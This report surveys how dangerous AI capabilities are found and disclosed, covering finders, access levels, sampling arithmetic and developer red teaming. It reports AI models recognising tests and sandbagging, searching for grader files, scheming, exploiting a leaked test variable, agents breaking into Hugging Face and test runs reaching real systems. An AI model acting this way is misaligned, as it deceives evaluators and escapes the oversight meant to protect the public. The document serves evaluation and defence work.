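# Who finds dangerous AI capabilities: red teamers, independent evaluators and contractors

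## Who counts as a finder and how a finding travels

General-purpose AI models write software, explain laboratory methods and operate other programs, and some of these skills could help a person build a weapon or break into a network. Models can also develop skills that their developers didn't plan, and these can go unnoticed for some time. People therefore look for dangerous capabilities both before and after a model's release. Some work for the developer, some work for contractors, non-profit evaluators or governments, and others work independently.

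Suppose a leading AI company tests a model partway through training and discovers that it can find and exploit security holes in critical infrastructure without human help. The company tells a government office set up to receive such reports, and that office alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which checks the result while the company tightens security around the model. Over the next year, agencies and the company use the model to find and close the holes, so that when a hostile state builds a similar model, its attack achieves very little.

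O'Brien and colleagues invented this case for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In this hopeful scenario, somebody looked at the right moment, understood the result and knew whom to call, and the people who took the call had a year to work before anyone hostile had the same capability. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the others are met.

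### What makes a capability dual-use

A dual-use capability is something a model can do that has legitimate uses and could also cause serious harm. Many researchers call this a "dangerous capability".

The nearest thing to an official US definition comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order defined a type of model, the "dual-use foundation model", by high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. It gave three ways in which a model could pose such a risk:

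1. It substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. It enables powerful offensive cyber operations by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities.
3. It permits the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

O'Brien and colleagues borrowed this wording because they had nothing better. They interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and academia, many of whom independently complained that definitions of this kind are too vague. Nobody had fixed how much risk counts as "serious", so companies could not tell which test results to report. A company that fears liability for keeping quiet will report everything and overwhelm the recipients, while one that fears its report might fall outside the legal protections for reporting will send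 less than it should. Policymakers also cannot tie requirements to an undefined threshold. The problem is worst for the third item, because researchers still disagree about how to measure something like autonomy. The three items were only examples, and the IAPS paper would add persuasion, manipulation and political strategy.

A dangerous capability is different from an incident or a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, and a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a policy on safety or security. A model can have a dual-use capability when no incident has happened and its developer would see no flaw, because the model works as the developer hoped and nobody has misused it yet. The main argument for a separate warning system is that a capability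 can be reported before it causes harm.

### Finders, coordinators and defenders

The scheme in the IAPS paper has three roles. A finder is the person or body that first identifies a dual-use capability in a model. A coordinator receives reports from finders, sorts them and passes them on. A defender is anyone who can act on a report, including government agencies, AI developers, companies that rent out computing power, and firms that synthesise DNA to order and can screen their customers' requests.

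The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a shorter version written for Congress, would make the coordinator an office in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The office would cost about $8 million in its first year and handle between 100 and 1,000 reports annually, most of them from five to ten companies. Working groups of agencies, companies and civil society would support it, with one group for each kind of threat.

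The office is deliberately small. The memo identified no immediate concern in the models of the time and proposed an office to give early warnings, which Congress could enlarge later. It probably needs enlarging now, because an office designed for occasional warnings would have a steady caseload. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a synthesis that more than 100 scientists, officials and company staff discussed at a meeting in May, several developers now report that their tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and some report the same for cyberattacks.

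The roles come from software security, where someone who finds a hole in a program customarily tells the vendor privately, gives it time to write a patch, and only then tells the public. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has brokered such exchanges since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the process as a finder repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one". CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides it into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix. CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* points out that one organisation often fills several roles, and this is the normal case in AI. A developer is usually both the first finder and the first defender, so it can restrict its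 own model the same day, but it also has to raise the alarm about a model it wants to sell.

### Where the software analogy breaks

A good patch closes a security hole and leaves the program as useful as it was. Even for ordinary weaknesses in machine-learning systems, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches often close the hole only partially and cost money or reduce performance. It advised people who disclose such weaknesses to put mitigations ahead of patches. A dual-use capability is harder to patch because nothing in the model is broken. The skill that lets a model find unknown security holes for an attacker also helps defenders find and close them, and a developer who trained it away might ruin the model as a programming assistant.

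Defenders therefore have to rely on measures outside the model. They can limit who uses it, guard its files against theft, or harden likely targets. These measures take time, which the IAPS scheme is meant to provide. Defenders have that time only while hostile actors either don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. Publication would reveal the capability, and hostile actors could get a model by stealing it or by downloading an equally able one that a competitor has trained and released.

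The analogy also assumes that there is a vendor to notify. CERT/CC once had to handle a weakness that affected every image or text classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of fitting a neural network. It had no obvious party to notify, because the inventors of the method had deployed nothing and nobody had a list of the products that used it. Capabilities raise a similar difficulty, since a skill that appears in one company's model after a larger training run will probably appear in its rivals' models soon after. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes that coordination centres tag each report of a flaw that carries over between models, and that companies and agencies subscribe to the tags that concern them. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) had already argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that AI needs its own disclosure process, because reporting of harms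 was still largely ad hoc.

The disclosure system for software vulnerabilities is itself under strain. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) introduces an article by Melissa Hathaway, in which she argues that frontier models now find exploitable vulnerabilities at a speed and scale that upset the balance between discovery and repair. If she is right, a report that a model is good at finding vulnerabilities will tend to come with many that somebody needs to fix.

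### Four gaps

O'Brien and colleagues compared their scheme with what existed in 2024 and named four gaps. The evaluation gap was a lack of reliable tests and of agreement on which capabilities endanger the public. The reporting gap was that finders had reasons not to tell the government, including fear of leaks and legal trouble. The coordination gap was that no US body had the task and the money to receive reports and pass them on. The defence gap was that no one was clearly responsible for some risks, especially new ones such as models that deceive or act autonomously.

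The gaps remain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* still describes AI auditing as immature, with benchmarks that developers game and models soon outgrow.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or could not tell which channel applied. Only three of the 12 systems let a reporter stay anonymous. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Recipients did not share reports by default, so someone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to report it to each company. The survey is indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities because these systems take flaws of every kind, but an outsider who found such a capability would face the same forms.

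Coordination has weakened in the United States. Executive Order 14110 required companies to send certain test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so at least one agency received them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that since the order was revoked, neither BIS nor the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, has a mandate to compel reports or enforce anything about them. Mehta also thinks that researchers have put far more work into discovering capabilities than into making sure discoveries reach someone who will act on them.

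### The vocabulary of testing

A tester who wants to know whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus might try red teaming, an open-ended attempt to make a model show harmful abilities or behaviour. The tester would use any approach that came to mind to get harmful help from the model. Another option is an evaluation, a defined test with a scoring rule, which somebody else should be able to repeat. For example, the tester might write 200 questions about laboratory technique, fix the correct answers in advance and count how many the model gets right.

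Red teaming finds things nobody thought to test for, but it is a poor measure of danger. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes current exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, without checking whether a user could do something with it. It also criticizes the reports for rarely comparing the model with what a motivated person could manage using ordinary web search. In an uplift study, researchers make this comparison by having one group attempt a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with the model's help and another group attempt it without, then measuring the difference.

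Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. A model may fail when a tester asks once and plainly, then succeed with better prompts, software tools, more computing time per answer or further training. Elicitation means bringing out the most a model can do, and a tester who does too little of it will report that a model is safer than it is. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation and match what a likely misuser could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

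Safeguards such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on access are meant to prevent misuse of a model's capabilities, but they can also hide those capabilities from testers. If a model refuses to discuss viruses, the tester learns something about the safeguards but almost nothing about what the model knows. To measure that knowledge, developers keep a helpful-only model, a version that they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. Tests with the safeguards on show what an ordinary customer could get, while tests on the helpful-only version come closer to showing what a thief could get from a stolen copy.

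The last distinction is between capability, which is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity, which is what it tends to do unasked. A model that breaks into a network on instruction has shown a capability. If it breaks in as a shortcut while doing an unrelated task, it has also shown a propensity. Propensity is harder to test because some models can now tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites the case of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that Apollo's results could not count as reliable evidence about the model's alignment. The problem is milder for capability tests, because models can deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, but cannot fake a success. A working exploit proves that the model can write one, but a failed attempt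 may only mean that the tester or the model did not try hard enough.

### Five steps and five groups

A finding has to get through five steps before it does any good: access, test, judgement of severity, report and response.

In the infrastructure case, the company had access that nobody outside could match, because it had a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one point in its training. It ran an evaluation, and then somebody had to judge how bad the result was. Developers make this judgement under a safety framework, a published policy that links capability thresholds to required safeguards. The IAPS paper found no clear way to settle the matter when the company and a hired evaluator disagree. The report went to a government coordinator, and the company and the agencies responded together. In practice, much of what the public learns comes from the system card, the report on safety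 tests that a developer publishes with a model, and by then the model is usually out.

Five groups of people do the finding:

- Developers' own red teams work inside the company and can test a model while it is still in training.
- Contractors and outside experts test for a fee, with the developer as the client.
- Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test models or review a developer's claims and reach their own conclusions, in some cases as embedded evaluators with staff inside the company.
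- Government institutes, chiefly CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), test models for the state and pay contractors of their own.
- Researchers with no contract test whatever they can reach from outside, and nobody has to act on what they send in.

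## How access limits what a finder can detect

Access sets a ceiling on the later steps, because a finder can only report what they managed to get out of the version of the model they had. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted access into four main types:

- With black-box access, the finder sends inputs and reads outputs.
- With grey-box access, the finder also sees some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word.
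- With white-box access, the finder can inspect the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activations (the values the model computes while handling an input), and can train the model further.
- With outside-the-box access, the finder gets material about the model, such as its code, its training data and the developer's own test results.

What a finder gets in practice is often a mixture of these, so it helps to take the items one at a time.

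### From the public interface to staff interviews

A finder with only the public interface can establish that the product on sale will do something harmful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results match how the system behaves in practice. A failed attempt is much harder to interpret, because the finder often can't tell from queries alone whether the model lacked the skill, refused, or produced a good answer that a separate filter blocked.

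A helpful-only model removes most of that ambiguity. To learn whether the safeguards work, the finder also needs the version customers will use, with the same filters. Government testers don't always get this. UK AISI could not verify the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a finder who can read it may learn why an attempt failed, such as whether the model tried and got the chemistry wrong or deliberately held back. The reasoning isn't fully reliable, because the reasons models give for their decisions often don't match how they reached them. Developers also have a commercial reason to withhold the reasoning, because a competitor could train an imitation model on enough of it.

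Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on only a few harmful examples. A finder who can fine-tune can therefore look for dormant skills that no prompt brought out. Fine-tuning also helps address a concern raised by METR (2024) that a developer might have adjusted a model to fail the particular tasks in an evaluation. If a little training on similar tasks brings the skill back, the model probably already had it.

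Access to model internals lets a finder search for attacks systematically. The finder can calculate which small change to an input would make a harmful output more likely, make that change, and repeat. This produces strings of apparent gibberish that a human red teamer would be very unlikely to try. The advantage over only querying the model is smaller than it sounds, because an attack developed on one model sometimes works on another. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working on open models.

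Access to a model's internals could matter more for showing that a failure is absent than for finding one. A query can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but no finite number of queries can prove that none exists. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. If nobody could tell from the model's activations whether a user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against the flattery than any number of even-handed answers. Nobody can yet do the same for a skill as diffuse as designing a pathogen. Casper and colleagues also say the methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains an open problem.

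Earlier checkpoints show when a capability or behaviour appeared, and whether it later stopped showing up in tests. Training data and records can show why. They also save time. A developer may have spent months finding settings that make fine-tuning work, and a finder who has to rediscover them may run out of time and report a weak result. The developer's internal findings let the finder focus on what the developer did not test.

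Staff can explain decisions that nobody wrote down. METR's proposed approach to investigating incidents combines interviews with transcripts and a study of the training conditions, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Interviews are useful for finding leads but make poor public evidence. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes an agreement that lets the evaluator publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or the evaluator can establish it independently.

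### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argue from these differences that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every possible input to a model, so the result depends on which inputs the tester thought of. A developer who knows the test questions can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. They conclude that audits needing more scrutiny should have deeper access, and that auditors should always publish what access they had, because nobody can interpret the result without knowing this.

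Developers object that deeper access could leak the model or their trade secrets. This worry is reasonable and partly about safety, since a stolen model comes without the developer's filters and monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies also fear evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals.

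Casper and colleagues respond to the risk of leaks by citing precedents. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under contract and professional rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. A developer could host auditors on site, or let them run analyses remotely without copying the weights. Auditors could also write their tests using a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a bigger source of leaks than auditors, because AI companies constantly hire each other's researchers.

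Developers can protect some secrets from outside evaluators more easily than others. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes diffuse information, which is valuable only in bulk, from concentrated information, which fits into a few sentences. A developer can protect training data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. If an evaluator learns an important algorithmic trick, the developer can do little except rely on a non-disclosure agreement. Casper and colleagues warn that even with remote access, some internal quantities would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. They say that designing a remote interface that is both flexible and secure is an open research problem.

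Evaluators also have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a test set loses its value if the developer gets hold of it. An evaluator who runs confidential questions on the developer's computers needs some assurance that the developer won't train on them.

For dangerous capabilities, the case for access to helpful-only models and fine-tuning seems strong, because both correspond to things a real attacker could do. The case for access to model internals depends more on how the methods for studying them may improve.

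### The arithmetic of missed findings

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on a fraction p of attempts. If a finder makes n independent attempts, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in twenty. A finder who stops after ten attempts will probably miss the capability, because the chance of seeing at least one success is only about 40%. With sixty attempts, the chance rises to about 95%. Few attackers would mind a 5% success rate if they could retry easily and check whether each attempt had worked.

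The same formula shows that a clean result can be weak evidence. Zero successes in ten attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 26%, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. With larger samples the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so it is about 5% after 60 straight failures and about 1% after 300.

Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that several agents each cost tens of thousands of dollars to evaluate on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. Few finders can afford to repeat such a test sixty times.

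Some events are also much rarer than one in twenty. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in the summer of 2026 and found three cases in which a model had reached real systems outside the test, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Counting each case as one run, this is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a finder who reviewed 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of seeing at least one.

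All of this is the optimistic version, because the formula leaves out at least three problems.

Weak elicitation is the most familiar reason testers miss a capability. The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on both the model and the tester's method. Suppose a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts with plain requests, but three times in ten with good tools and prompts. Sixty plain attempts would reveal the capability about 6% of the time, and ten skilled ones about 97%. METR similarly argues that users of a widely released model will try many different approaches, so one tester's failure to elicit a capability is weak evidence that all of them would fail.

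Attempts may also be correlated. Suppose a model can always break into one kind of network in twenty and never into the others. Its average success rate is still 5%, but a finder who picks one kind of network at random and attacks it sixty times has a 5% chance of discovering the capability, while the formula gives 95%. Attacking sixty different targets would be far more likely to reveal it with the same number of attempts. Anthropic's three cases may be a real example. Irregular, a firm that builds test environments, traced its customers' public disclosures to a single fault in one scenario. If those disclosures include Anthropic's cases, then one in 47,000 is an average of a much higher rate in the faulty scenario and a rate close to zero elsewhere.

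The remaining problem is that the model may recognise the test.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call this evaluation awareness. O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that, besides sandbagging, an aware model can present itself as safer and more cooperative than it is. Either behaviour breaks an assumption behind most testing. According to *When can we trust model evaluations?*, running a model on a set of tasks without further training gives a trustworthy result only if the model isn't gaming the evaluation.

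According to the summary of a November 2025 talk by Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, models' awareness of being tested started at 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reached 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning (Hobbhahn, 2025, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" to learn how the test would score them. When researchers suppressed the awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased, and when they added it, the behaviour decreased. So a model that behaves well in a test may be doing so partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

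The effect of test awareness on a search for capabilities depends on when the model recognises the test. Suppose a model has a probability p = 0.05 of succeeding on each attempt. If it recognised the test at random on a fifth of attempts and failed each of those on purpose, sixty attempts would still reveal the capability about 91% of the time, compared with about 95% if it never recognised the test. But recognition is unlikely to be random. If the model recognises exactly those tasks that look like a weapons test and holds back on all of them, p is zero in the test whatever it is outside, and paying for more attempts will not reveal the capability.

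The usual proposed remedy is deeper access. Apollo Research (2026) argues that external evaluators need white-box access because a deceptive model that recognises tests could look benign in every behavioural test. A finder who can read the model's reasoning may see mentions of the test, and one who can fine-tune the model may recover a hidden skill. Reading the reasoning reveals only the awareness that the model writes down, so the published percentages for test awareness could be too low.

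Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks to pursue goals beyond the task at hand. This is somewhat reassuring about models' motives, but a model that holds back only to get a good score would mislead a finder just as much.

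### Days before release, months during training

Limited time restricts a finder much as limited access does, because it reduces the number and quality of attempts the finder can make. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before release but got four. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

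More testing time before release would help with elicitation, but some risks arise earlier. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that an AI agent working inside a company could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside machines, even during training. Tests just before release do nothing to prevent this. METR compared this to research on dangerous pathogens, where security rules apply long before there is a product.

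In 2025, the idea that limited access would make evaluators miss dangers was mostly a forecast. By September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) could cite an actual case, the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo argues that no test of the final checkpoint could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model.

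Apollo also thinks the final checkpoint can be the wrong place to look for scheming, meaning a model that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In its July post, it argued that a scheming model escapes detection only under two conditions. It must be good at choosing when to misbehave, and its reasoning must be too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other situations. Both might hold at the end of training and not in the middle. Apollo therefore proposes that outsiders examine the training run itself, in three ways:

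1. They test intermediate checkpoints, to catch a tendency while it is still visible.
2. They inspect the training data, to see whether the model was scheming in situations where training rewarded it.
3. They review the developer's decisions. A developer who sees alarming reasoning and trains on nicer-looking examples, and does this often enough, may end up teaching the model to hide such reasoning.

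Most of this could run alongside training, so it need not delay a release.

The argument is plausible but untested. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and says no one knows how to test for it properly because no one has yet seen a schemer emerge outside experiments. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

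The argument is also stronger for propensities than for capabilities. Training mostly adds skills, so a model that could find security holes halfway through can usually still find them at the end. A final test can therefore still detect a capability, but only late. That delay matters because employees may have used the model for months by then and a thief could have taken a copy. A final test can also come too early. UK AISI describes a better schedule as testing a model when it passes the previous best during training, and again after release when the developer adds tools or outside researchers find new ways to draw out its abilities.

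### Whether access yields evidence

Even if a developer granted everything on the list above, that access might not produce useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that evaluators' new access does.

Chen and colleagues explain why more data on AI agents doesn't automatically support claims about them. An agent may reach the right answer by a shortcut, so an evaluator has to check the whole record of what it did. These records are too long for people to read, so evaluators use other AI systems to search them, and those systems need checking too. In the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, the AI systems that helped with the analysis repeatedly left out evidence and were overconfident, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). But major findings emerged only after OpenAI had supplied more complete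 data, so the investigators needed the access even though they still had to do a great deal of work to get evidence from it.

METR and Apollo claim that outsiders need deep access to find certain things, not that access guarantees they will find them, so this objection doesn't refute them. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The objection does count against any company that presents access as if it were a safety result.

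Access is more likely to produce evidence when the evaluator starts from a claim that could turn out to be false. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that a developer should be able to make:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests find no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
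4. Monitors would detect reasoning about it.

Each claim needs different material, and the arithmetic above applies to all of it. For the claim about internal use, suppose an evaluator with access to a million transcripts reads 1,000 at random and finds no subversion. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of the transcripts, or 3,000, could still contain attempts. The evaluator would be far from establishing "never", even with access to every transcript.

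Apollo's head of research said in December 2026 that OpenAI had given Apollo access to only part of one model's training, and OpenAI's research chief called that a misrepresentation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). If Apollo is right, it could establish at most that this part of the training did not reward subversion.

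## Developers' own red teams

A developer's own staff don't have to negotiate for access, and they can run a model for days on the company's computers. But they work for the company that wants to sell the model, and somebody above them decides what to do about their results.

### From threat model to decision

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long accounts of their testing, and their procedures are similar enough to describe together.

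The team begins with a threat model, which describes who might do harm and what help they would need. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, uses two for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a known weapon. In the second, a moderately resourced team with expert backing makes a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international finance that costs billions.

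Developers choose test tasks based on their threat model. OpenAI thinks the main obstacle for a novice trying to make a known pathogen is a lack of hands-on laboratory skill. For this threat, it therefore tests whether a model can work out why experiments went wrong and supply knowledge that specialists rarely write down. One test has 322 virology questions, each with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Expert virologists averaged 22% on this test.

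Test tasks quickly stop being useful. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the hacking puzzles that Anthropic ran from the Cybench benchmark on each of ten attempts, so a stronger model could not score higher. Old tasks also leak into training data. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a known flaw to exploit. Astra failed, but recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead. In a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, staff who read the transcripts noticed that some versions of the model had worked out how many right answers to expect, because a variable in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. For newer biology tests, OpenAI uses unpublished results from outside scientists.

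The next step is elicitation, in which Anthropic runs its automated biology tests on several checkpoints and on a helpful-only version. It gives the model search and research tools, studies the failures, rewrites the prompts, and reports the highest score from any version. Expert red teaming and uplift studies take too long to repeat each time, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier checkpoint and used the automated scores to argue that the final model was comparable. This is a sensible way to save time, but it could miss a skill that appeared late in training and that the automated tests don't cover.

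On its four tests for the novice threat, OpenAI corrects for refusals by counting each one as a right answer, which gives a cautious upper estimate. Astra's results were as follows:

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
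| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, one of them only because of the correction. On the 60-question tacit-knowledge test, the percentages correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals. The correction probably didn't change the verdict. SecureBio leaves refusals out of its scores, which would give Astra 38 right out of 44, or 86%. A bigger weakness is that OpenAI thinks two of the tests Astra passed may be saturated, meaning they no longer separate strong models from stronger ones, and is considering retiring both. It treats Astra as "High" in biology as a precaution and says laboratory uplift studies could change its mind.

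OpenAI set the thresholds in the table by translating its safety framework into numbers. The framework defines High in words, as meaningful assistance to novices in creating known severe threats. Three of the four thresholds are roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and the fourth is the experts' consensus. For harder tests of whether a model could help an expert create a new threat, OpenAI chose thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting them is difficult.

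Anthropic has similar trouble with wording. Its threshold for new biological weapons refers to "significantly" helping a capable team, and Anthropic concedes that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already do this. It interprets the threshold as meaning help closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and says it will probably revise the policy to match. This narrower reading is more useful, but the company is interpreting a threshold that binds it.

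The experts then write up their results. At Anthropic, colleagues comment on the write-up and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how the model changes the company's risk assessment. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient and the leadership decides. So at both companies somebody can overrule the red team, and nobody outside the company has a vote. Anthropic can also change its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as independent.

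The public sees a system card, which can run to hundreds of pages and still leave out a lot. OpenAI publishes a summary of its internal report on safeguards, without details that might help attackers, and keeps its biological scenarios private, though it showed them to selected outsiders. NPR reports that system cards can give little detail about how developers reached their results. Safety reports can also be late, as when Google DeepMind went weeks without publishing one for its flagship model in spring 2025, and the first version was light on details, according to Obsolete.

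### Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic's safety framework tied each capability threshold to a set of protections called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. One threshold, which required ASL-3 protections, was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below this threshold but had improved on tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next frontier model, even if it had not established that the model needed them.

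That model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. It clearly outperformed 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks, including ones about acquiring a virus, and its behaviour in expert red-teaming sessions was more concerning. Some outside red teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

This is evidence of a large improvement, but none of it showed that a novice could use Opus 4 to make a weapon. Anthropic said that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, and that the closer a model gets to the threshold, the longer it takes to determine this. But the framework, as Anthropic described it, required the stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

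Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. These included classifiers, payments to people who reported ways around the classifiers, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. The classifiers are separate models that check Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 standard. It also reserved the right to remove the new protections from Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

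Obsolete quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as telling TIME that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible. Obsolete's main complaint was that Anthropic had not kept its 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. By May 2025 Anthropic had published broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The decision on Opus 4 may well have been right, but the episode shows that a commitment does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it.

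### Claude Mythos Preview

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic had much stronger evidence of a dangerous capability, and its framework played no part in the main decision.

Early signs during training worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely, to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. It had not held such a review before. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

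Anthropic reports that in testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to. Zero-days are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. The oldest one it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. One of its browser attacks combined four flaws to break out of two sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to contain malicious code.

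Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with earlier models in a controlled test on the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had found many crashes in Firefox 147 but had turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic built the test from this work. It gives the model 50 groups of crashes, with five attempts for each group, and the model has to use a flaw to copy a secret file. Mythos Preview picked out the most exploitable flaws very reliably. Nearly all of its successes relied on the same two flaws, but it still did better than its predecessors when Anthropic removed those two and ran the test again. Altogether it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably. The test left out Firefox's sandbox and some other defences, so a success would not by itself have compromised a real user's computer.

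Outside testers with access to an early checkpoint also found limits. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed in a simulation of industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

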